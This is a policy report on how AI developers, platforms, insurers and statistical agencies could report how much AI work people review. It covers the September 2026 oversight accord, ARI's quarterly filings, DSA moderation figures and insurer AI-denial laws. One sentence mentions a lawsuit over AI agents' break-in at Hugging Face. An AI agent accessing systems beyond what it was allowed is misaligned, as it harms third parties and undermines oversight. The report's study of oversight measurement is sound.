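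The White House accord of September 2026 deals more directly with controls inside companies. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to set up four layers of oversight. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an external auditor or evaluator checks them independently. A committee of independent board members receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

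In December the companies agreed to dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists from a White House statement:

| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that monitors the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and schedule for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
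| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent board members to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, and it doesn't commit companies to publishing any statistics. A company could hire an auditor in December, receive its first report a year later and show it only to the board. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the administration announced no way to enforce it.

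The accord could still affect review statistics through the internal standards due in January. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. If they adopted one definition of human review, their auditors could check whether all six companies follow it, and lawmakers could later use it. But the companies could equally agree on standards that don't mention human review.

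### ARI's quarterly filings

Soon after SB 53 became law, ARI argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that "mere transparency is insufficient". In August 2026, ARI published its alternative, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law that combines minimum safety standards, government inspections and mandatory reporting on the automation of AI research. In October, DiMolfetta reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026) on an ARI framework that would give the federal government more information about AI's role in developing new models.

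The August blueprint covers developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Unlike California's revenue test, these thresholds would cover a company that was training a very large model but had no products to sell.

Each developer would file a confidential report with the federal government every quarter. The reports would use figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous AI work in each of four broad categories. Developers' own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's work the AI did, could only supplement these figures. Developers would also report how often people check the work. ARI gives the example of "the share of autonomous outputs examined by a human".

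This share is review coverage for the work that AI does by itself. It has the same weaknesses as other coverage figures, including that "examined" could mean only a glance. The word "autonomous" may be a bigger problem. Suppose AI systems produce 10,000 outputs in a quarter and people examine 2,000 of them, so coverage is 20%. The company then decides that 5,000 outputs were not autonomous because an employee had typed a correction along the way. If 1,500 of the examined outputs are among the remaining 5,000, coverage rises to 30%, even though people examined no additional outputs. ARI would leave measurement rules to the regulator, which would have to decide early what counts as autonomous.

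ARI partly addresses the quality of review by pairing the share with a test of whether oversight is "meaningful". The test covers whether people can and do step in before the company builds on an AI system's output, whether supervisors have enough information to verify that the system is safe, and whether review procedures give people real control over decisions that AI would otherwise make alone. The most demanding condition is that the volume and speed of automated actions must allow a supervisor to assess or verify each distinct action.

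Leading developers might already fail that condition. If all of the 30,000 daily changes to Anthropic's main code repository counted as automated research and a person spent ten minutes on each, reviewing them would take 5,000 hours a day, or 625 people working eight hours each. Many of the changes are surely trivial or unrelated to research, and one change can contain many separate actions. A regulator would have to decide whether checking a sample is enough, because under a literal reading companies would normally answer "no" and the test would stop distinguishing between them.

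ARI would never penalise "a truthful disclosure alone", so a developer could admit to failing the test without being punished for the admission. It would punish knowingly false statements and failure to keep required records, but protect developers that correct mistakes in good faith. This is a sensible way to get honest figures, but it also means that a company could lawfully report 2% coverage every quarter unless the regulator used its other powers. A filing could lead to an inspection, stricter reporting duties or a finding that the developer had broken its own safety framework, and it could inform the next round of safety standards.

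Between quarterly reports, developers would have four business days to report a "material change" in how far they had automated research. ARI borrowed both deadlines from the reports that US stock market regulators require of listed companies. The blueprint sets no numerical threshold for "material", and gradual change could stay below almost any threshold, so the quarterly reports may be more useful than the urgent ones for detecting it. The share of research at Anthropic that Claude leads rose by about 25 percentage points between February and August, an average of roughly four points a month. A rule requiring a report after a ten-point rise in one month might never have applied, but two successive quarterly reports would have shown a large rise.

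### Voluntary figures, a larger agency and bills in Congress

Under IFP's proposal, developers would publish automation figures voluntarily, while Congress would make other disclosures compulsory. IFP also wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. CAISI would advise senior officials and AI companies directly. The money would partly address Cotra's worry about understaffed agencies.

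Publication would be the default, though Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which carries IFP's recommendations, says the most sensitive information may be suitable only for the government. It also says that companies now disclose little or none of this kind of information voluntarily. Asking for more voluntary disclosure is a rather weak response to that problem. The two companies that volunteered figures in September left out review coverage.

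OpenAI has said that companies should be required to track progress publicly. Its June 2026 federal blueprint, which Khan (2026) discusses in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would write the approach of the state laws into federal law and then override those state laws. CAISI would measure recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems improving their successors. A duty to track progress would probably produce figures on capabilities and speed, which developers already like to publish, and a company could fully comply without counting any human reviews. In a comment on the federal AI action plan, METR asked the government to measure how far leading developers had automated research and how much they relied on AI, which is closer to measuring delegation.

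Any federal law must also define the activity it covers. Toner and colleagues use "AI R&D automation" for any use of AI that accelerates AI research and development. Such a broad definition suits research better than legislation, because a reporting duty with that scope would cover both an autocompleted line of code and an experiment that an agent designed and ran by itself. ARI's focus on autonomous work is narrower, but it creates a boundary that companies can exploit, as the example of the 10,000 outputs showed.

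Bills in Congress mostly concern other kinds of disclosure. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which House members from both parties introduced in March 2026, would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set rules for what the largest developers disclose about how they train and test their models. Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reports on a September measure that would have the FTC enforce disclosure by certain AI companies. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a June draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". If Congress passed that draft in 2027, it could block the Illinois audits before the first one took place. ARI would instead let a developer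 satisfy a state rule by following a federal rule on the same conduct, provided the federal rule protects the public at least as well. States could still set stricter rules.

| Scheme | Who reports | What covers internal AI work | To whom, and how often | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | State emergency office, every three months or on the developer's own schedule | Up to $1 million per violation |
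| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, from January 2027 | Much as in California | State regulator, on similar terms | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois's Act | Same thresholds as California | Same summaries, plus an audit from 2028 | State emergency agency every three months; audit published yearly | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it | Model reports that consider oversight and automation | AI Office, before release and at least every six months for top models | Fines under the AI Act |
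| Hiroshima process | Volunteers | Descriptions of risk management | The public, through the OECD | None |
| White House accord | Six companies | Audits of internal controls | Board committee, with no reporting interval | None |
| ARI (proposed) | Developers of the largest models that spend $100 million a year on training | Share of computing for autonomous work; share of autonomous outputs that people examined | Federal government, quarterly and after material changes | For false statements or missing records |
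| IFP (proposed) | Frontier AI companies | Automation figures, including frequency of review by task | Mainly the public, voluntarily | None for these figures |

### Objections and replies

Companies worry most openly about trade secrets. Don Beyer, the lead Democratic sponsor of the House transparency bill, said its drafters didn't want companies "giving away their secret sauce", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026). SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish if they describe and justify the redaction. ARI would keep the filings confidential and exempt trade secrets in them from freedom of information requests. It would publish summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight, which it considers less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public than the other categories. Publishing summaries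 on these topics is a good choice for review coverage.

The risk of lawsuits is harder to address. Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, told Bloomberg Government that the House bill seemed designed more to create "further avenues for litigation" than to provide transparency. Companies have reason to worry, as OpenAI already faces a class action over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. ARI's promise not to penalise truthful disclosure applies only to the regulator, and its blueprint explicitly gives developers no immunity. If a company's public summary showed that people examined 5% of its agents' work, and an unexamined agent then caused damage, plaintiffs could easily use the summary as evidence. This risk would also give the company less reason to measure how much work people examine, unless the law required it.

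Standards can also come too early. The Carnegie group warns that premature rules may entrench ineffective policies, while delay may leave people exposed to serious risks. ARI would address this by putting only broad categories in the statute, leaving the measurement rules to a regulator, and letting the whole scheme expire after nine years unless Congress renews it. This flexibility can make trends harder to follow. If a regulator changed the definition of "examined" from opening a change to leaving a written assessment of it, reported coverage might halve even though reviewers behaved as before. Companies could report under both definitions for a quarter or two, so that readers could distinguish the effect of the new definition from changes in how people review.

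Flexible rules also require trust in whoever writes them. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, said companies might be wary of FTC rulemaking while critics accuse the agency of politicisation. ARI does not specify which agency would run its scheme, but suggests the Department of Commerce as one option. One of IFP's criteria for new policies is that they should not create a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse, which may help explain why it prefers voluntary figures.

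SB 53 and ARI's proposal largely spare smaller firms. SB 53 states an aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and its main duties fall on companies with over $500 million in revenue. ARI intends to cover only a handful of developers, using a threshold based on computing power. But computing power is an imperfect measure of capability, as ARI acknowledges, because models trained with less of it may eventually match today's best. A small company could also delegate nearly all its research to another company's agents and never train a model large enough to reach the threshold. ARI would have the regulator review the threshold regularly and eventually replace it with one based on what models can do.

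The cost of reporting depends on which figure the government asks for. Developers already log which changes merge and who approves them, and a random sample of 400 changes is enough to check a coverage figure. Checking every quarter would mean examining 1,600 changes a year, a small job for companies that spend at least $100 million a year on training. ARI's test of meaningful oversight would cost much more, because somebody would have to interview reviewers, judge what they understood and trace how their decisions affected the work. IFP's criteria favour new policies that cost little or bring clear benefits even if the feared risks never appear. A quarterly coverage count meets that standard more easily than ARI's test, though it is weaker evidence of whether the reviews were any good.

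## What could firms that use AI be asked to report?

A few laws already make social media platforms and health insurers, though not AI developers, report on decisions they delegate to AI. Large platforms in the EU publish how much of their moderation is automated, how accurate the automation is and how many human moderators they have. Some US states have begun asking insurers how often AI helps them refuse to pay for treatment. Governments also publish lists of their own AI systems, though these contain few numbers.

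### Content moderation under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires the closest working example of regular statistics on delegated AI work. Article 15 requires platforms to publish reports on their use of automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. Article 42 requires platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU to report every six months, break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language, and state how many human moderators cover each language.

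Platforms must also log individual decisions. When a platform removes or restricts a post, it must give the user a statement of reasons and send a version without personal data to the European Commission's public database. *Automated Transparency* (2024), a legal and empirical study, calls this approach "revolutionary" compared with periodic reports or audits. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) explains that each entry separately records whether software detected the content and whether the decision was not, partially or fully automated. "Partially automated" could mean that a moderator studied the flagged post or that they clicked "confirm" without reading it.

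TikTok's figures show what such reports can contain. According to *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026), the company removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them by automated systems without human review. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

The remaining 5.9% comes to about 6.1 million removals, or roughly 13 per moderator per working day. That count omits posts that moderators examine and decide to leave up, so these figures alone aren't enough to tell whether their workload has risen or fallen since 2024.

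TikTok also reported that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct", according to Social Media Today. If the same rate applied in 2026, about 2.3 million of the automated removals in those six months were mistakes. The 97.6% figure depends on how TikTok confirms a decision. If it counted as correct every removal that no user successfully appealed, the true error rate would be higher, because many people don't bother to appeal.

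Independent dispute bodies set up under the DSA overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of the disputes they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. This doesn't contradict TikTok's 97.6%, because people mostly take a dispute that far when they think the platform was wrong. The bodies had reviewed only about 1,800 cases involving major platforms, out of hundreds of millions of decisions.

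### How good the platforms' data are

Early reports were hard to compare because each platform chose its own format. The Commission therefore introduced compulsory templates, and the first reports to use them covered the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the reports of eight large platforms against the 630 million entries that those platforms had sent to the database. All eight had problems. The table shows how many actions some of them took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms, which should be the same in both places:

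| Platform | Entries in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube, excluding adverts | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |

The platforms were no more consistent about automation, and they evidently didn't share an understanding of "automated" even though they used a common template. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no database entries as fully automated. X marked nearly all its entries as involving no automation, even though it had supposedly acted on the posts the day they appeared, a combination Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. For adverts, YouTube's two totals agreed to within 2%, but its two figures for the automated share were far apart.

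X scored worst of the eight on the quality of its database entries but tied for best on its report. The researchers suspect that separate teams prepare the two. Anyone who had read only the report would have thought X was very transparent, so it is useful for outsiders to have a second record to check a company's summary against.

The accuracy figures are also easy to misread. Facebook reported accuracy of 100%, precision of 96% and recall of 52%. Precision is the share of the system's removals that were right, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that it caught. Suppose 1,000 of a million posts break the rules. A system that removes 542 posts, 520 of them correctly, has roughly Facebook's precision and recall. It makes 502 mistakes (22 wrong removals and 480 misses), but its accuracy is 99.95%, which rounds to 100%, because almost all the posts were harmless and it left them alone.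 A firm that reported only the accuracy of its AI could therefore hide many errors.

*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), an audit of the first 353 million entries, found that all the platforms met the formal requirements but most omitted important optional details. Platforms did not always provide even compulsory information. Only Facebook and Instagram gave accuracy figures for all 24 official EU languages, and Pinterest gave no breakdown by language.

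### Health insurers and denials that involve AI

Many US health insurers require "prior authorisation", in which the insurer decides before a treatment whether it will pay. Mistakes here can be more serious than a wrongly deleted video, and several states have passed or considered laws on AI's role:

| Bill | What insurers would report about AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Washington SB 5395 | Percentage of prior authorisation denials "aided by" AI, yearly | Law; first reports due by 1 October 2026 |
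| Maryland HB 820 | Whether AI or other software helped make adverse decisions, quarterly | Law; in effect since 1 October 2025 |
| Maryland HB 697 | Use of AI or automated decision systems, quarterly | Died in April 2025 |
| Maryland HB 795 | Number of grievances over AI-assisted denials that a person reviewed | Sponsor withdrew it in February 2026 |
| California AB 682 | Number of denied "contested" claims that AI had processed | Governor vetoed it in October 2025 |
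| Rhode Island H 7190 and S 2010 | How AI contributes to decisions, with data on reviewers' time and reversals | Senate passed an amended S 2010 in June 2026; held in the House |
| Utah SB 319 | Whether the insurer uses AI to review requests | Law; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Alabama SB 63 | Yearly certificate that the insurer's use of AI meets set conditions | Law; in effect since 1 October 2026 |

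Washington comes closest to collecting a simple statistic on delegation. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) has insurers report the percentage of denials "aided" by AI, but it does not define "aided". If AI summarised the medical records behind all of an insurer's 10,000 denials but recommended refusal in only 2,000 of them, the insurer could defend reporting either 100% or 20%. The public may not see the percentage, because it isn't among the figures that the law tells the insurance commissioner to publish.

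Maryland's wording is broader. The Maryland Insurance Administration's *Updates to Carrier Reporting Form for Adverse Decisions and Grievances* (2025) tells insurers to report whether they used "an artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" in an adverse decision. Read literally, that includes a simple rule that rejects requests with a missing form, so the reported share could approach 100% without revealing much about AI. The state planned to include the first figures in its annual report due in December 2026, according to slides by its insurance commissioner, Grant, in *Questions for Group Discussion*.

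Maryland also has a trigger, meaning a change in a reported figure that requires a set response. Under the law amended by the Maryland General Assembly's *Emergency Room Services and Post–Acute Care* (2026), if an insurer's adverse decisions for a type of service grow by 10% in a year or 25% in three years, it must explain the increase. An insurer that gained 10% more members could set this off without becoming any stricter. The withdrawn HB 795, the Maryland General Assembly's *AI Health Insurance Accountability Act of 2026* (2026), had a trigger specific to AI. It would have required an insurer to review an AI tool if more than a set percentage of the denials made with that tool led to grievances within six months.

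Neither Washington nor Maryland asks insurers what share of AI-assisted denials a clinician reviewed. Both states require a clinician to make such decisions, so any insurer that obeyed the law would report 100%. Kwei's *Use of AI for Utilization Review Denials*, prepared for the state's insurance regulator, explains that in Maryland AI "may not deny, delay, or modify health care services". Georgia requires a clinician to approve AI-assisted denials, and Indiana has a similar rule for reducing payments. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026), a law firm's survey of that year's legislation, mentions no reporting of review in either state.

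The Rhode Island bill goes further than any of these laws. The House version, *The Transparency and Accountability in Artificial Intelligence Use by Health Insurers* (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2026), would require state regulators to send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report. For each insurer, the report would give the average time reviewers spend on each claim and on denials, the share of claims that patients appeal, and the share of denials that the insurer reverses. If AI was a substantial factor in a denial, the denial would be void unless a clinician with the same type of licence as the one who ordered the treatment approved it. The Senate passed its amended version 38–0 (Rhode Island Senate, 2026), but the House held the legislation for further study, according to the ACLU of Rhode Island's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance (H 7190, S 2010A)* (2026).

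California's bill would have counted denials in which AI had processed the claim at any point, but a serious drafting problem limited the count to "contested" claims, which the California Legislature's *Health care coverage reporting* (2025) defines as claims with missing information. An insurer could therefore have reported zero such denials even if its AI had wrongly rejected thousands of complete claims.

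The governor vetoed the bill for a different reason, writing in the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025) that its reporting requirements were "duplicative and conflicting" with those of another new law. Insurers had also complained about the cost of new data systems, and one of the two state departments expected to spend about $3.4 million a year administering the bill. Most of that money would presumably have gone toward the bill's other requirements, such as breaking denials down by procedure, diagnosis and patient demographics. The governor's objection is a good reason to add a few figures to an existing report, as Maryland did, rather than create a new one.

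### What governments record about their own AI

The US government publishes a yearly inventory of its AI uses. The 2025 edition lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that better reporting, new uses and a large jump at NASA had probably all contributed to the increase.

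An inventory of uses can't measure how much work a government delegates. A chatbot that ten employees occasionally consult and a system that sorts a million benefit claims each count as one use.

Agencies must take extra precautions with "high-impact" uses, which can significantly affect people's rights or safety. A use can qualify whether or not a person oversees the decision, FedScoop reports. This rule is sensible because an agency could otherwise take a system off the high-impact list by having someone sign off on its output. The safeguard fields cover testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring and appeals. They record whether a safeguard exists, not how many decisions a person checked.

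Many agencies leave these fields blank. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a website that analyses the published data, counts 445 high-impact uses, only 16 of them with a reported appeal process. For any given safeguard, about seven in ten agencies gave no information. Agencies may have safeguards they didn't report, but the blanks make the inventory nearly useless for judging human oversight.

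The UK's register for public bodies, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, includes questions about how often a body uses a tool, what human decisions and review accompany it, and how people can appeal. The answers are mostly prose, so a body can write that trained staff review every recommendation without saying how long each review takes or how often staff disagree with the recommendation.

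### The EU AI Act requires oversight but no statistics

The EU's AI Act deals with human oversight more directly than the DSA does. For "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and pricing health insurance, Article 14 requires providers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too readily, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires firms that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the systems' logs for at least six months.

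Neither article requires a general statistic on human review. A bank could comply without telling anyone how many loan decisions its staff examined or changed. The nearest exception applies only to police, who must send authorities a yearly report on their use of AI to identify suspects from recorded images. Article 14 requires two people to verify certain biometric identifications separately before anyone acts on them, but it doesn't require a count of how often they disagree.

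These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026). The delay leaves time to add a reporting duty, and the logs would give firms some of the data for it.

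### A minimal report for a deploying firm

Four figures would cover most of what these schemes miss:

| Figure | What the firm would count |
|---|---|
| Decisions made with AI | Cases that AI decided, and separately cases in which it recommended an outcome to a person |
| Share reviewed before taking effect | Cases that a person with the power to change the outcome examined first |
| Share reversed | Cases that reviewers changed, and separately cases that the firm changed after an appeal |
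| Reviewer time per case | Median minutes spent examining a case, separately for approvals and refusals |

The first figure separates deciding from recommending because Washington's "aided" and the DSA's "partially automated" don't clearly distinguish the two. It should include approvals as well as refusals, because an insurer's AI can wrongly approve useless treatment and a bank's AI can wrongly approve loans that people can't repay. For review time, a median is better than the average used in the Rhode Island bill, because a few very long reviews can raise an average even if most take seconds.

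The share reversed is the figure that readers are most likely to misinterpret. Consider an invented insurer whose AI recommends 10,000 denials in three months. Clinicians review all of them before they take effect and overturn 200, so the insurer reports coverage of 100% and a reversal rate of 2%. Two very different situations would produce that report, assuming that clinicians never overturn a correct denial:

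| | Accurate AI, careful reviewers | Inaccurate AI, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Denials AI recommended | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 250 | 2,000 |
| Errors that reviewers caught | 200 (80%) | 200 (10%) |
| Reported reversal rate | 2% | 2% |
| Patients wrongly denied treatment | 50 | 1,800 |

Reviewer time would help to distinguish them, though it measures attention as imperfectly here as in code review. If the median review took 12 minutes, a reader could reasonably believe that clinicians had looked at the records. If it took 20 seconds, the 2% would look much worse.

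Appeals after the denial would help more, provided that the insurer reports them properly. Suppose that one in ten wrongly denied patients and one in a hundred correctly denied patients appeal, and that every appeal reaches the right result. With the careful reviewers, patients would win about 5 of 103 appeals, or 5%. With the inattentive ones, they would win 180 of 260, or 69%. The second figure is plausible, since 72% of appeals to California's managed care regulator in 2023 led to a reversal. Yet the 180 successful appeals are only 1.8% of the 9,800 denials. The insurer could truthfully advertise that it reverses fewer than 2% of its denials on appeal, so the report should also give the number of appeals.

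The insurer's appeals staff might be as inattentive as its first reviewers, and patients who are very ill may not appeal. Outside clinicians could provide a more reliable check by re-examining a random sample of the denials that reviewers upheld. In a sample of 200, they would expect to find about one wrong denial in the first situation and about 37 in the second. At half an hour per case, this would take 100 hours of clinicians' time every three months.

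## What could statistical agencies measure?

Statistical agencies already survey tens of thousands of firms about AI, so they could estimate how common unreviewed AI work is across a whole economy, which reports from individual insurers or platforms can't show. But no major official survey in the US, the EU or the UK appears to include a question about how much AI work people check.

### What the official surveys ask

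The US Census Bureau runs its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) every two weeks. The questionnaire includes the question "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in any of its business functions?" (U.S. Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey*, 2025). Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of firms said yes (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026).

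A supplement that ran in the winter of 2025–26 came closest to asking about delegation. Firms could tick that they had used AI to "perform a task previously done by an employee", and then say whether AI had taken over a small, moderate or large number of tasks. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag, 2026), a review for the US think tank Economic Innovation Group, reports that 10% of AI-using firms had replaced tasks in this way, and that 71% of those chose "a small number". Only about 3% of AI-using firms, or roughly one in 200 of all firms, therefore reported that AI had taken over a moderate or large number of tasks.

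This could greatly understate delegation. An insurer whose AI sorts a million claims a year could honestly tick "a small number", because sorting claims is one task. A new company whose AI agents have always written its code might not tick the box, because no employee ever did that work. The supplement has no question about whether anyone checked the results.

EU countries ask firms a common set of questions every year, and Statistics Norway's *Survey on ICT Usage and E-Commerce in Enterprises 2026* (2026) gives them in English. The main one is "Does your enterprise use any of the following Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies?" One option covers technologies "automating different workflows or assisting in decision making". A firm whose AI agent approves refunds by itself would tick this option, and so would a firm whose manager asks a chatbot for advice.

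The EU form also asks firms that process personal data with AI whether they have "any measures to check the results generated by AI technologies for possible biases". Its examples are comparing models, examining training data and creating synthetic data. A firm could answer yes even if nobody read any outputs, or no even if people checked every output for factual mistakes.

The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. National figures ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. The European Commission published the specifications for the 2027 survey in July 2026, according to Europalov's *Europeisk næringslivsstatistikk* (2026), so any further question common to all countries would probably have to wait until 2028.

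The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) lists technologies, such as large language models and robotics, in its fortnightly business survey and counts a firm as an AI user if it reports using any of them. The ONS's *Artificial intelligence in UK businesses* (2026) reports that 35% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in June 2026, up from 12% in late 2023. The ONS had just added questions about how extensively firms use AI, and 10% of the AI users said "extensively". The results don't cover human checking, but the ONS is exploring ways to measure "agentic workflows" and aims to choose its priority topics by March 2027.

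The UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) asked AI-using firms more directly about the absence of people, and 5% said they had "tools or systems that make decisions automatically without human involvement". The question covers only decisions, and a firm could answer no because an employee clicks "approve" at the end.

| Survey | Firms using AI | Closest question on delegation | Closest question on human checking |
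|---|---|---|---|
| US BTOS | 17–20%, all sizes | Whether AI performs tasks that employees used to do, and roughly how many | None |
| EU enterprise survey | 20%, ten or more employees | Whether AI automates workflows or assists decisions | Whether the firm checks results for bias |
| ONS business survey | 35%, ten or more employees | How extensively the firm uses AI | None in the published results |
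| UK Business Data Survey | 41% of firms with digitised data | Whether tools decide without human involvement | The same question |

### Proposals for new official data

Most proposals to extend these surveys are about jobs. According to Goldschlag, two bills in Congress and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan would bring together federal measurement of AI in an AI Workforce Research Hub. A bipartisan group of senators has asked the agencies to count the hires, job postings and layoffs that firms attribute directly to AI. ARI, which proposed the quarterly filings for developers, organised a letter in which economists asked the Department of Labor for better data on AI and jobs.

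Goldschlag's eleven recommendations include asking about AI every year in the Census Bureau's large Annual Business Survey, whose AI results currently appear about two years late. Goldschlag also recommends adding questions about hires and departures due to AI to the monthly survey of job openings, and using a household survey to ask workers which tasks they use AI for and how intensively. According to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026), the Census Bureau wants to repeat the AI supplement and move three questions into the permanent survey, on generative AI, AI's effect on total staff, and its effect on new staff.

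None of these proposals would measure how much of AI's work people check, and employment figures are a poor substitute. If ten clerks used to decide claims and now approve an AI system's decisions, the firm will truthfully report that AI has not changed its headcount. In the BTOS, more than 95% of firms reported no effect on employment.

Goldschlag also wants AI developers to share data with statistical agencies, which could match a developer's business customers to official records. An agency could then estimate how heavily each industry uses AI without relying on anyone's memory. This would help measure delegation but not review, which developers generally can't see.

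### Why firms' answers can mislead

The BTOS asks one respondent to answer for the whole business, including every location, subsidiary and division. At a bank where the loans team checks every AI recommendation and the marketing team checks none, no single answer about review would be right. The respondent may not know what each team does. The ONS found that larger firms were much more likely to be unsure how extensively they used AI. Employees also use AI without telling anyone, which may be one reason why 55% of employees in the ONS's figures use it for work or education while 35% of firms report using it.

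Small changes in the wording of a survey question can have large effects on the answers. Until November 2025, the BTOS asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services". When the Census Bureau changed this to "any of its business functions", the share saying yes rose from 10% to 17%. "Review" is vaguer than either phrase, as the answers to the LeadDev survey showed.

Respondents may also answer an easier question than the one on the form. The software analytics company DX asked developers at more than 400 companies how much of their code AI wrote, and the average answer was 51.9%. In *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026), DX treats this as an estimate of how much work developers delegate, assuming they think about how often they ask AI for help rather than how many lines it produces.

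AI inside other software is even harder to count. A recruiter may not know that AI ranked the applicants. The EU form's question about cloud services tells firms to leave out AI features embedded in other software. In the BTOS supplement, firms that say they don't use AI in any function skip the questions about tasks. A question about review placed among those questions would miss firms that use AI without realising it, and those firms are probably among the least likely to check its work.

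### How many firms an agency would need to ask

Suppose that 20% of AI-using firms let AI work go out without any human review. If an agency gets answers from a simple random sample of 1,000 AI-using firms, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 2.5 percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.025

If one firm in five uses AI, the agency needs 5,000 responses to find 1,000 firms that use it. Only 10% to 15% of firms answer the BTOS, so at that rate the agency would have to contact between 33,000 and 50,000 firms.

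The U.S. Census Bureau already contacts many more than that. Its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026) describes six panels of about 200,000 businesses each. One panel should yield 20,000 to 30,000 responses, including 4,000 to 6,000 from AI users, and reduce the margin of error to about one percentage point. The agency could therefore get a national estimate by adding a question to this survey.

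Breaking the result down by industry is harder. An industry with 200 AI users in the sample would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points, and agencies also withhold figures that could identify individual firms. Measuring a trend takes a large sample too. With 1,000 AI users in each of two years, a rise from 20% to 23% could easily be chance. The actual margins would usually be somewhat wider, because agencies give some firms' answers more weight than others'.

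A larger sample wouldn't fix a bias in who responds. If 20% of firms skipped reviewing AI work, and 10% of them answered the survey compared with 15% of the other firms, the survey would put the share skipping review at about 14%. That error is more than twice the sampling margin.

The share of firms that skip review can also differ from the share of AI work that goes unreviewed. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of US firms used AI in a business function, but that those firms accounted for 32% of employment. The 20% of firms that skip review may leave little AI work unchecked if they are mostly small, or most of it if they include the largest firms.

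### What work records show about review

Software companies' own records avoid some of these problems because nobody has to remember or define what happened. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from Jellyfish, which sells analytics on engineering teams. The data cover about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. They include code changes, progress on assigned tasks, calendar entries and the use of three AI coding tools.

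Chen and Stratton compared changes in work at firms that adopted AI early with changes over the same period at firms that adopted later or not at all. After firms adopted coding agents, their engineers produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests. But the number of tasks that firms finished and put into use did not clearly rise, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%.

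Code review appears to have been the bottleneck. Reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision, so people at these firms evidently hadn't stopped reviewing. The results depend on the assumption that early and late adopters would otherwise have developed similarly. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates vary largely because some firms take longer over security checks and legal approval. That is plausible, but better-managed firms might also adopt sooner.

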